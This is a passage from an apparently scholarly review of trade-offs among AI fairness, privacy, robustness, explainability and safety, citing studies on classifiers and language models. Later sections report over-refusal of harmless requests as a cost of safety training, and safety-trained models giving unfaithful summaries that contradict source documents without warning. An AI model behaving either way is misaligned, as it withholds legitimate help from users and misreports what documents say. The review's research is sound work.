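Better prediction also helps, as Hellman points out. If the PPV and the share of defaulters caught both rise to 95 per cent in the original credit example, the false positive rates fall from 20 and 5 per cent to 5 and 1.25 per cent. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but reliable applicants in group A are still four times as likely to be refused. The conflict has therefore nearly disappeared when measured by the difference between the rates, but is unchanged when measured by their ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the choice between these measures is less harmless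 than it looks.

### Changing the decision or the conditions

Another response is to keep the predictions and change the decisions based on them. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the minimum penalty to defendants rated low-risk and the maximum to those rated high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups then equals the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a ten-month gap would give black defendants who do not reoffend penalties about two months longer, on average, than those of their white counterparts. Cutting the gap to one month would reduce this difference to about six days, without any change to COMPAS.

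In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the dilemma comes from analysing decisions in isolation, and that reformers should also look at the social conditions around them. If two groups had equal opportunities to earn and save, their default rates might converge, which would make fairness measures easier to reconcile. Hedden likewise suggests that tax or criminal justice reform may sometimes be a better remedy than changing an algorithm.

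This is the most attractive of the replies because it deals with the harm itself, but whoever runs the system often cannot do it. A legislature can change penalties and taxes, while a bank has to decide on this month's applications with the base rates as they are. The bank can soften a refusal, for example by offering a smaller credit limit, but it still has to choose which errors to make.

### What a fairness score contains

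A regulator who gives the credit model 80 out of 100 for fairness has therefore chosen which measures to include, which groups to compare, whether to use differences or ratios, and how much each measure counts. The model in the table has equal PPVs but false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent, so it could get full marks or poor ones depending on those choices. The regulator would still have to choose after asking the public. Burda and van Otterloo (2026) surveyed 51 people for *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* and found broad support both for equal error rates and for ignoring sensitive attributes, although equalising error rates may require separate cutoffs for each group.

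The choice of fairness measure also affects how systems compare. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten instruments to ten leading AI models and found that the order of the models depended on the instrument. Adding more measures does not solve this problem. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of tests of a certain broad kind and still fail another test of that kind. A fairness score is therefore already an aggregate before anyone combines it with scores for privacy or safety.

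Transparency also has parts that must be combined, but they conflict less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who demand an explanation might want audits of accuracy, information about the training data, or the factors behind a particular decision. A bank can provide all three, with a technical report for experts and a short letter for applicants. If it writes good letters but omits the audit, someone still has to decide how much the letters make up for the omission.

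Like fairness, safety can conflict with itself. A self-driving car that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle hits fewer pedestrians, but other cars run into it from behind more often. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of accident, but as long as they are imperfect, deciding how readily the car should brake means judging how much each group's injuries count. Any single score for the car's safety requires the same judgement.

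## How improving one property can damage another

The fairness theorems rule out certain combinations of measures for every system whose predictions are imperfect. Conflicts between different properties are seldom so absolute, and they have three main sources. A method that improves one property may damage another, as when a bank protects its customers' records with a training technique that makes its credit model less accurate for small groups. One property may require information that the bank cannot collect or disclose without violating another. Or the bank may lack the money or time to achieve both. The source matters because the bank can replace a method or increase a budget, but neither helps if a fairness test needs data that the bank is not supposed to hold.

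Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviewed research on five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to state how uncertain a prediction is. Cresswell checked each pair of properties in both directions and found cases in all ten pairs where work on one property damaged the other. Because the review deliberately concentrates on harm, it shows what can go wrong but is poor evidence of how often it does. Most of the experiments concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, rather than language models.

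### Private training and small groups

A trained model can reveal whose records it was trained on. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an attacker who enters a person's details and gets an unusually confident answer can guess that the person was in the data. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. It does harm when being in the data is private information, for instance if a bank trained the model only on customers in debt counselling.

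Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. Take two datasets, d and d′, which are identical except that one of them contains a certain person's record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the model can depend on any one person's data. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding a record can make any outcome at most 11 per cent more likely. Many researchers use an ε of about 8, which allows a record to make an outcome nearly 3,000 times as likely. Even this gives some protection. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that if an attacker knows one of 18 equally likely people was in the data, the attacker has at most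 an even chance of picking the right one.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples and calculates each example's gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. It then adjusts the parameters according to the average gradient. Private training adds two steps. It first clips the gradients, shrinking any that are larger than a bound C to size C, which limits each person's influence. It then adds random noise in proportion to C to hide the influence that remains.

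Clipping affects groups unequally when the model has more to learn from one of them. Suppose a batch contains 90 loan applicants from a majority, with gradients of size 0.5, and 10 from a minority, with gradients of size 4 because the model predicts their repayments badly. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the majority has a total influence of 90 × 0.5 = 45 and the minority 10 × 4 = 40, or 47 per cent of the total. Clipping each gradient to a maximum size of 1 leaves the majority's influence at 45 but cuts the minority's to 10 × 1 = 10, or 18 per cent. If the two groups' gradients are at right angles to each other, clipping also changes the direction of the combined update, from 42 degrees away from the majority's direction to 13 degrees. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), which Cresswell co-wrote, attributes the unequal effect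 mainly to such changes of direction.

The noise further weakens the minority's influence. If its typical size is 5, the noise is a ninth of the majority's influence and half of the minority's. If the bank raised the bound to 4, clipping would no longer affect anyone and the minority would regain its 47 per cent. But the noise would grow to 20, which is still half of the minority's influence and now almost half of the majority's. The groups would be more equal mainly because the majority would be worse off. Lowering the bound reduces the noise, and *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that a smaller bound can delay the accuracy gap that noise causes. The best bound therefore depends on the dataset.

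Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect on images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Without private training, the network recognised 97 per cent of the 8s and 99 per cent of the 2s. With private training at an ε of 6.23, it recognised 77 per cent of the 8s and 98 per cent of the 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93 per cent, so most of the loss came from combining them. Private training also reduced the accuracy of a gender classifier, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, more on the darker-skinned faces than on the lighter-skinned ones.

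Later work found that this result does not always hold. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that the minority did not always lose more accuracy on two standard datasets, Adult and Dutch. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private and ordinary training on six datasets. With the settings that worked best for ordinary training, private training widened the accuracy gap on four. An earlier study had suggested that engineers could avoid this by choosing settings, such as the size of each training step, specifically for private training. Doing so narrowed the gap on three of the six datasets but eliminated the effect on only one. It also weakens privacy somewhat, because the choice of settings can itself leak information about the data.

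The choice of fairness measure matters here too. Demelius and colleagues found that private training did not significantly widen the gap in positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe had relied on, on any dataset about people for which they could calculate it. *FAIRPLAI* (2025), which covers five datasets and values of ε from 0.1 to 10, also reports that the effects vary with the dataset and the sensitive attribute.

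The gap between groups can narrow even as a model gets worse. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) trained privacy-preserving models on data that included a bank's marketing records. Among customers whose true outcome was favourable, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for those under 25 and by 35 points for older ones. Among customers whose true outcome was unfavourable, it rose by 4 and 2 points respectively. The model had moved towards predicting the unfavourable outcome for everybody, which makes groups look more alike. Similarly, a credit model that refuses all applicants has equal false positive rates across groups, but it is not an improvement.

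Medical imaging provides the best evidence that the conflict depends on the method. Berrada and colleagues first trained a network on 14 million public images, then used private training on 224,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The private model scored 89.2 per cent and an otherwise similar non-private one 90.0 per cent. On a second set of X-rays, gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger with private training than without it. The network had less to learn from the private data because it could already recognise shapes. A bank may find this harder, since loan records have no obvious public equivalent of the 14 million images.

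### The data that a fairness test needs

To compare false positive rates between ethnic groups, a bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Cresswell points out that collecting and storing these labels exposes people to leaks and hacking. Deleting the labels protects applicants from that exposure but makes discrimination against them harder to detect. No change of training method removes this conflict between privacy and fairness, because the comparison requires the labels.

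One compromise is to leave the labels with an outside auditor, who publishes only totals with some noise added. Suppose the credit model refuses 450 of 9,000 reliable applicants from the majority and 20 of 100 from a minority, so the true false positive rates are 5 and 20 per cent. With an ε of 0.1, a standard way of making a count private adds noise with a typical size of 10 people. The published rate for the majority would still be close to 5 per cent, but the rate for the minority could easily come out at 10 or 30 per cent. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) explains that the noise stays the same size as the group gets smaller, so it distorts the group's rate more. The audit is therefore least precise for small groups, which are the ones it is most likely meant to protect. A larger sample would help, if the minority has enough members.

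Correcting unfairness can also put privacy at risk. Each person contributes a hundredth of what a model learns about a group of 100, but only a ten-thousandth for a group of 10,000, so members of small groups are easier to detect in the training data. Research that Cresswell cites found that fairness methods can strengthen this effect by making a model give more weight to small groups and memorise their records. The same methods can also make groups less distinguishable to the model, which protects people against simple attacks but not against those that take group membership into account.

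In 2026, however, Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on several kinds of model and found no uniform increase in leakage. A method that imposes a fairness constraint during training reduced the risk for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. The smallest groups remained the most exposed with every method. The need for data to test fairness therefore conflicts firmly with privacy, but training a model to be fair affects privacy much less predictably.

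### Training against manipulated inputs

An attacker can sometimes change a model's answer by altering an input so slightly that no person would notice. The main defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the procedure searches within a fixed limit for the alteration that causes the largest error, then trains the model on the altered version.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, tried this on a standard collection of small photographs with the same number in each of ten classes. These are the error rates, in per cent, for the two classes that the ordinary model found hardest and the two it found easiest:

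| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal photos, ordinary training | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Normal photos, adversarial training | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Manipulated photos, ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Manipulated photos, adversarial training | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Adversarial training caused the most new errors on normal photos of cats and also protected cat photos the least against manipulation. On normal photos, the gap between the error rates for cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. Even here, whether the disparity grew depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

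The classes were equally large, so rarity cannot explain the result. Xu and colleagues explain it with a simple model of two classes, one more spread out than the other. For example, suppose a measurement averages −2 in an easy class, with a standard deviation of 1, and +2 in a hard class, with a standard deviation of 2. The most accurate cutoff between them is −0.34, which misclassifies 5 per cent of the easy class and 12 per cent of the hard one. Now suppose an attacker can shift any measurement by 1 towards the other class. The best defence is to choose the cutoff as if the averages were −1 and +1. Most of the easy class lies close to its average, so the cutoff has to move away from that class, to 0.24. On unmanipulated inputs, the new cutoff misclassifies 1 per cent of the easy class and 19 per cent of the hard one.

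*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training tends to widen gaps that already exist in ordinary models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) both confirmed and qualified this. It calculated how large a change 22 robust models can provably withstand in each class, and found larger absolute gaps between classes in the more robust models. But its full results also show that relative inequality tends to be lower in those models, and that the worst-protected class tends to do better. One model scored 0.34 for its worst class and 0.65 for its best, while another with a smaller absolute gap scored 0.05 and 0.16. The first is the better choice for security, since even its worst class has more protection than any class in the second.

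This research is only indirectly relevant to discrimination because it deals with classes such as cats and cars, not groups of people. It matters directly for safety when the poorly protected class is pedestrians.

Adversarial training can also expose training data, because it can give individual examples more influence on the model. Cresswell cites a 2019 test of six defences against manipulated inputs, all of which made it easier to infer whether a particular example was in the training data (membership inference). Evidence is mixed on whether privacy-preserving training makes models easier to manipulate. Some studies found that it does, but an earlier version of Cresswell's review also cites work that found the opposite.

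### Explanations and statements of uncertainty

A bank that uses a complicated model may explain a refusal by approximating the model. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the outputs. The weights indicate which features, such as income or debts, mattered most for this applicant.

This gives an attacker more information than a bare yes or no. If the model trained on an applicant's record, it may behave differently near that person's details, and the fitted formula then differs too. Cresswell reports that attackers can use such differences to improve membership inference, but doesn't say by how much. The conflict arises partly because any explanation reveals something about the model. A bank can reduce the risk by adding noise to its explanations, but then two requests about the same refusal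 may produce different reasons.

Approximate explanations can also hide bias. The altered copies often do not resemble real applications, so a dishonest developer could build a model that recognises them. The model would discriminate against real applicants but ignore ethnicity when assessing the copies, and LIME would wrongly indicate that ethnicity played no part. Bias can also enter without dishonesty. Research that Cresswell cites found that common explanation methods often describe a model more faithfully for some groups than for others. Private training tends to make explanations even less faithful, because the added noise obscures how the model's inputs relate to its outputs.

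Making a model's statements of uncertainty fairer by one measure can make the resulting decisions less fair. Suppose a medical model gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses, and the list contains the right one for 90 per cent of patients overall but only 80 per cent of patients in one ethnic group. Equal treatment seems to require 90 per cent for everyone, which the developers can achieve only by giving longer lists for that group. But Cresswell and others found in experiments that people choose less accurately from longer lists, so the change could make doctors' final diagnoses less accurate for that group.

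### Properties that improve together

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions, including helpful ones. For example, a filter for abusive comments should give a sentence the same score whether it mentions a man or a woman, so training the filter to be robust to such substitutions also makes it fairer. Robustness to manipulated inputs can also raise accuracy when there is little training data, because it makes the model less likely to memorise accidental details, but it usually lowers accuracy when there is plenty of data. Transparency can put pressure on developers to correct any unfairness it reveals, but it can also help dishonest users exploit the system.

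Explainability need not reduce accuracy much either. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* reports a comparison in which logistic regression was 83.8 per cent accurate and a neural network 84.1 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so a bank can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the formula instead of relying on an approximate explanation that might hide something.

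Adding privacy upset this balance. At a strict ε of 0.1, the accuracy of logistic regression fell to 62.6 per cent, with wide variation, while the network's stayed at 84.0 per cent. The two models may have used different privacy techniques, so interpretability may not explain the gap. Still, two properties that are compatible on their own may conflict when a bank adds a third.

In the same comparison, a network trained for both privacy and fairness was more private and fairer than the ordinary network, and only about one percentage point less accurate. Its accuracy was 83.0 per cent, and the gap between groups was 4.8 percentage points, against 13.1 for the ordinary network. A network trained for fairness alone did worse on both measures, with 79.3 per cent accuracy and a gap of 5.7 points.

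### SiloBank

Cresswell uses a fictional bank, SiloBank, to illustrate the danger of treating properties separately. The bank has a new model for credit card applications. One team approves the model's robustness and explanations, and another finds no bias. The privacy team asks for better protection, so the developers retrain the model with differential privacy. This satisfies the privacy team, and the bank starts using the model. Months later, a married couple who share their finances apply for the same card, and only the wife is refused. Other women with sound finances report refusals, and internal auditors find that the model heavily disadvantages women.

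Every team did its job, but the model changed after the fairness team approved it. This is a believable account of how organisations work, but private training does not reliably widen the gap in acceptance rates between groups. Demelius and colleagues could compare acceptance rates on five datasets. When they judged models by accuracy, private training significantly widened the gap on two of them.

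A simple rule that any change to a model cancels all earlier approvals would have protected SiloBank. Cresswell's fictional auditors go further and recommend teams that cover several properties. The rule would reveal the damage, but someone with authority over both privacy and fairness would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Whether accuracy should come first

Cresswell accepts that fairness methods, adversarial training and private training often reduce a model's accuracy, and that usefulness matters most. A model that predicts badly is useless to a bank however fair and private it is. But a bank can't lawfully deploy even the most accurate model unless it complies with laws on discrimination and data protection, so the bank can't put accuracy before everything else. This argument doesn't apply where there are no such laws.

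Overall accuracy is an average, so a bank that looks only at that figure can miss large changes for individual subgroups. In tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, fairness methods changed overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 per cent, but accuracy for subgroups shifted by up to 33 per cent. A system does need a minimum level of accuracy. Above that minimum, a small loss of accuracy may be reasonable in exchange for a large gain in privacy.

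### Whether joint improvement is feasible

Training time alone can make it unrealistic to improve many properties together. In one experiment on 60,000 photographs of plants and animals, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 8 hours for ordinary training and about four days for private training, so they completed private training with only one combination of settings. Better settings might have reduced the harm to rare species. Adding adversarial training would take longer still, because it creates altered versions of each example, and private training has to calculate gradients example by example. Trying every combination of five methods would require training 2⁵ = 32 models, which would take 128 days on the same equipment at four days each.

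But a bank can notice damage without training 32 models. It can run all its tests on the one model it intends to use, and look for the cause only if a result has become worse. Cresswell goes further and recommends that developers measure how each method affects every other property. That is worth the effort when a system can do serious harm, but probably not for every minor update.

Cresswell accepts that improving some properties together may be close to impossible. Cresswell therefore recommends that developers first rank the properties by importance, together with users and the people whom the system will judge, and then test for interactions and manage them according to that ranking. Neither objection defeats this modest version of the argument. Research since 2025 supports it, but also weakens some of the review's general warnings. The effect of private training on minorities varies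 with the data, the settings and the measure of fairness, so a bank can't rely on a standard figure for the harm and has to test its own model.

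## Whether the properties rise and fall together in language models

Most of the conflicts described so far were found in classifiers, and most of the studies compared a few properties on a few models. Language models allow a broader test because researchers can ask a hundred of them the same questions. If trustworthiness were a single underlying quality, models with more of it would tend to do better on every property.

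Suppose a model's score on each property *i* is λᵢ times a single underlying quality plus random error, with scores and quality in standard units. The correlation between the scores on properties *i* and *j* is then λᵢ × λⱼ. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, 0 that they have no linear relationship, and −1 that they lie on a falling straight line. If every property improves with the underlying quality, every λ is positive, and so is every correlation. Inaccurate tests could explain weak correlations, but clearly negative ones would be evidence against a single underlying quality.

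### The aiXamine study

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They sorted the tests into nine groups:

- hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements
- the security of the code a model writes
- robustness to deliberately altered wording
- robustness to unfamiliar styles and typing errors
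- refusal of harmful requests
- resistance to misuse, meaning that the model keeps refusing when users try to get round its safeguards
- handling of harmless requests
- privacy
- fairness

Each group's score is the average of its tests on a scale from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. A low score for handling harmless requests indicates over-refusal, such as a bank's chatbot refusing to explain how to "kill" a standing order because the word sounds violent.

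| Pair of groups | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wording and unfamiliar styles | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Hallucination and code security | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Privacy and refusal of harmful requests | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Harmless requests and refusal of harmful requests | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Harmless requests and resistance to misuse | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

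The negative correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that trustworthiness is a single quality, but they are also fairly loose. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. That share is 53 per cent for hallucination and code security but only 15 per cent for handling of harmless requests and resistance to misuse. Models that resist misuse well are therefore somewhat more likely to over-refuse, but many do not.

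Privacy correlated only weakly with the other groups. The correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute size, and six of the eight were not statistically significant. Without the correlation of 0.38 with refusal of harmful requests, the average falls to about 0.09, close to the 0.08 or so that unrelated scores for about a hundred models would produce by chance. Deniz and colleagues go too far in concluding that standard safety training does not address privacy, because the 0.38 correlation is almost as strong as the −0.39 correlation on which they base their claim that safety increases over-refusal.

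The privacy score may also hide relationships because it averages four tests that measure different things. Two check whether a model reproduces personal details, such as e-mail addresses, from well-known collections of documents. The other two check whether it refuses requests for personal data and whether it agrees with people about when sharing information is appropriate. If a training method improves results on some tests and worsens them on others, the average may hardly change.

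Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 30 models that handle both images and text. Overall trustworthiness correlated with general capability at 0.69, but most of its parts correlated only weakly with one another. Capability may therefore account for much of what the properties have in common.

### From one generation to the next

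Deniz and colleagues also compared older and newer models in seven families. The overall score is the plain average of the nine groups.

| Older and newer model | Overall | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (mini version) | +3.8 | −21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 4 | +1.2 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3 14B | +3.3 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B | −2.8 | −4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4.9 | −2.1 |
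| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast | +2.6 | +1.0 |

OpenAI's models are the best example of how an average can mislead. Their overall score rose only because resistance to misuse improved by 38.8 points. The average of the other eight groups fell slightly.

The table is weaker evidence that progress damages privacy. The two largest falls come from the least closely matched models. One comparison is between the full GPT-4o and the mini version of GPT-5, and the other is between a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a much larger one. In the four families where the two models were of the same size or product line (Qwen, Gemma, Claude and Gemini), privacy fell by 3.3 points on average. Grok improved on both scores and Gemma got worse on both. Deniz and colleagues infer from the exceptions that the falls result from choices about training and data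 and are not inherent to greater capability.

### Why a correlation does not show a cause

Even a strong negative correlation across models would not prove that improving one property makes another worse. Suppose company A's old model scores 88 for resistance to misuse and 68 for handling harmless requests, and its new model scores 92 and 74. Company B's old model scores 48 and 88, and its new model scores 52 and 94. Each company improved both properties, but the correlation across the four models is strongly negative because A's models are cautious and B's are permissive.

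Models from one company also tend to share data and training methods. Five of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models score above 98 for resistance to misuse and between 48 and 55 for privacy, so they are closer to one independent observation than to five. The intervals in the first table are therefore probably too narrow.

Positive correlations can mislead in the same way. A more capable model is likely to make fewer factual mistakes and fewer security mistakes in code, even though truthfulness does not make code secure. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the overall score rose from 59.0 to 73.4 as size increased from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but rose only about 3 points further as size increased to 27 billion. Including many very small models can therefore make properties look more closely connected than they are among the models that companies would use. To find out whether one property affects another,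 researchers have to change how they train a model and keep everything else the same.

### Training on human preferences

Developers commonly turn a raw language model into an assistant in two steps. They first fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of good answers, then train it on pairs of answers so that it favours the one people preferred. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured the effect of each step on four small models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless in general.

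The models failed to recognise 57 per cent of immoral acts before training and about 39 per cent afterwards, a 31 per cent improvement in moral judgement. But agreement with stereotypes rose by 150 per cent, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 25 per cent, and leakage of personal details from a conversation rose by 12 per cent. Toxic language hardly changed. Fine-tuning on examples caused most of the loss of truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping, while preference training caused most of the rise in leakage.

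Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to agree with users and do what they ask because people reward helpfulness. This would explain the stereotyping and the leaks, but it casts doubt on the moral improvement. The ethics test described 983 immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality, so the right answer was always yes. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with 1,152 biased statements, so yes was always wrong. A model that learned to say yes more often would look both more moral and more prejudiced, even if it had become no better at telling right from wrong.

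### Truthfulness and safety

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a conflict between truthfulness and safety and partly traced its cause inside a Llama 3 model. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes false answers more likely, and shifted the activity in the opposite direction by increasing amounts. They then measured the model's accuracy on a test of truthfulness and how often it complied with harmful requests.

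| Strength of the push | Truthful answers | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a small gain in a model's truthfulness reduced its safety only slightly, but larger gains made it dangerous. Some components of the model contribute to both false answers and refusals, so suppressing them to make the model more truthful also weakened its refusals. This is better evidence of a trade-off than a correlation across models would be, because all the measurements come from the same model.

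Making a model more truthful doesn't necessarily make it comply with more harmful requests. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions, but removed the part of each training update that would have changed the features linked to refusal. The model then complied with 0.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 2.9 per cent after standard fine-tuning and 0.8 per cent before any fine-tuning. Its average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 75.1 per cent, against 76.4 per cent with the standard method. Truthfulness rose only slightly, from 34.8 to 36.5 per cent on a differently scored version of the test.

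### Privacy can fall alone

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) showed that developers can damage privacy without affecting anything else, a possibility that the weak correlations in aiXamine leave open. The researchers wrote 3,000 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, each with two equally useful answers. The assistant asked before looking through e-mails or files in one answer, and used whatever it considered relevant without asking in the other. The researchers then trained copies of six models on one set of answers or the other.

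Models that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5 per cent of their accuracy in judging whether sharing information was appropriate. Models that had learned to act without asking lost 70 per cent on average, although none of their training examples contained an improper disclosure. They also gave private details to strangers in situations unrelated to office work.

This experiment deliberately taught the models to treat access to information casually, so some loss of privacy is unsurprising. The results from ordinary datasets are more worrying. Training on sympathetic conversations or customer-support chats reduced privacy accuracy by 17 to 24 per cent in two OpenAI models, while training on school mathematics had almost no effect. After the sympathetic and customer-support training, scores on a test of harmful tasks changed by at most 2 per cent, and general knowledge stayed the same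 or improved. A bank that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own support conversations and then repeated only its safety tests could easily miss a similar loss of privacy.

### Making models smaller

Companies often shrink models to save money and energy. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, studied a method that replaces each large table of a model's numbers with the product of two smaller ones. When they compressed a Llama 2 model this way, some properties improved and others got worse. The compressed versions revealed fewer e-mail addresses from their training data than the original, and altered wording usually reduced their accuracy less. But they revealed more personal details that users had mentioned earlier in a conversation, except when the prompt itself contained examples of such leaks. Their performance on moral judgement fell by up to 40 per cent when they had no examples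 to follow, and two of the three compression techniques made them noticeably less fair.

The two privacy results show that an average can hide large changes. A compressed model may have lost some of what it memorised in training, but also some of its ability to recognise when to keep a secret. The gain in robustness may be smaller than it seems, because Asante and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell under attack, and a model that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

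Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can damage many properties at once. Deniz and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version scored lower on all nine measures, but by very different amounts. Robustness to altered wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6, while handling of harmless requests fell by about one point. Another distillation method did much less damage to the same model.

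Some of the damage from distillation may be repairable. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, trained small distilled models on pairs of good and bad answers, while penalising changes in how the models handled ordinary text. In models derived from GPT-2, which dates from 2019, scores improved modestly, by 5.3 to 8.6 per cent for ethics and 1.6 to 4.8 per cent for truthfulness. The models' ability to predict text got worse by at most 1.6 per cent, and usually less than 1 per cent.

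### Safety training and faithful summaries

Safety training can also make a model less reliable at reporting what a document says. If a bank uses a model to summarise complaints, the summary should include a customer's claim even if it is false or offensive. The model may add a warning, but it shouldn't change the claim.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim models generally accept and the other contradicted it. They asked 22 model versions from eight families for summaries, and counted a summary as faithful if it kept the claim intact, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model's summaries were faithful less often when the model disagreed with the claim, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

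Preference training made the gap much larger. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On topics related to safety, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the document without any warning rose from 6 to 47 per cent.

The researchers retrained a smaller model without safety data to test whether that data was responsible. Faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points, but the overall gap narrowed only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80 to 48. Safety data therefore explains part of the problem on sensitive topics and little of it elsewhere, and the gain in faithfulness from removing it would not justify the loss of safety.

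Changing which answers the training rewards worked better. Zahraei and colleagues suspected that the usual preference data treats a faithful summary of a false claim as the worse answer. When they rebuilt the pairs with the faithful summary as the preferred answer and repeated only the preference training, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Instructing models to be faithful was less dependable. It helped most models but made five out of fifteen worse, in one case because the instruction also discouraged the disclaimers that had let the model disagree openly.

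### Over-refusal as a cost of safety training

Experiments give some support to the negative correlation between resistance to misuse and the handling of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues trained the same image-and-text model on two sets of 2,000 safety examples, one made up mostly of refusals and the other with fewer. The model trained mostly on refusals resisted 99.6 per cent of one kind of misuse that combined text and images, compared with 57.5 per cent for the other model. But when asked to point out dangers in a picture, a harmless request, it often began with an apology. It scored 67 on this task, while the other model scored 77.

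*Steer2Edit* (2026) reports similar evidence for text models. Retraining a whole model for safety increased refusals, but often led to over-refusal and a sharp loss of usefulness. A much more limited form of retraining hardly changed the model.

Rewriting the safety examples can reduce this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the refusals so that each began with reasoning about the risk. Their model scored 61.3 on a test of reasoning about images before safety training. Training on plain refusals reduced the score to 50.8, while training on the rewritten ones reduced it to 55.0, so the loss was about two-fifths smaller. Resistance to misuse stayed above 98 per cent in both cases. None of the eight existing methods they compared improved every property.

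Teaching a model to reason does not make it more trustworthy in general, however. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reviewed research up to June 2025 and found that models built for reasoning were often as vulnerable as others, or more so, in safety, robustness and privacy. Several of the studies also found that these models hallucinated more. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the improvement seems to have come from reasoning about the particular risk in a request.

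### How far the tests can be trusted

A benchmark score is only a proxy for a property. In aiXamine, the gap between a model's best and worst categories on a single test of resistance to misuse averaged 47 points. Two models with the same overall score may therefore fail in quite different situations. The same problem arose with fairness, where a single score combined measures that can give conflicting results.

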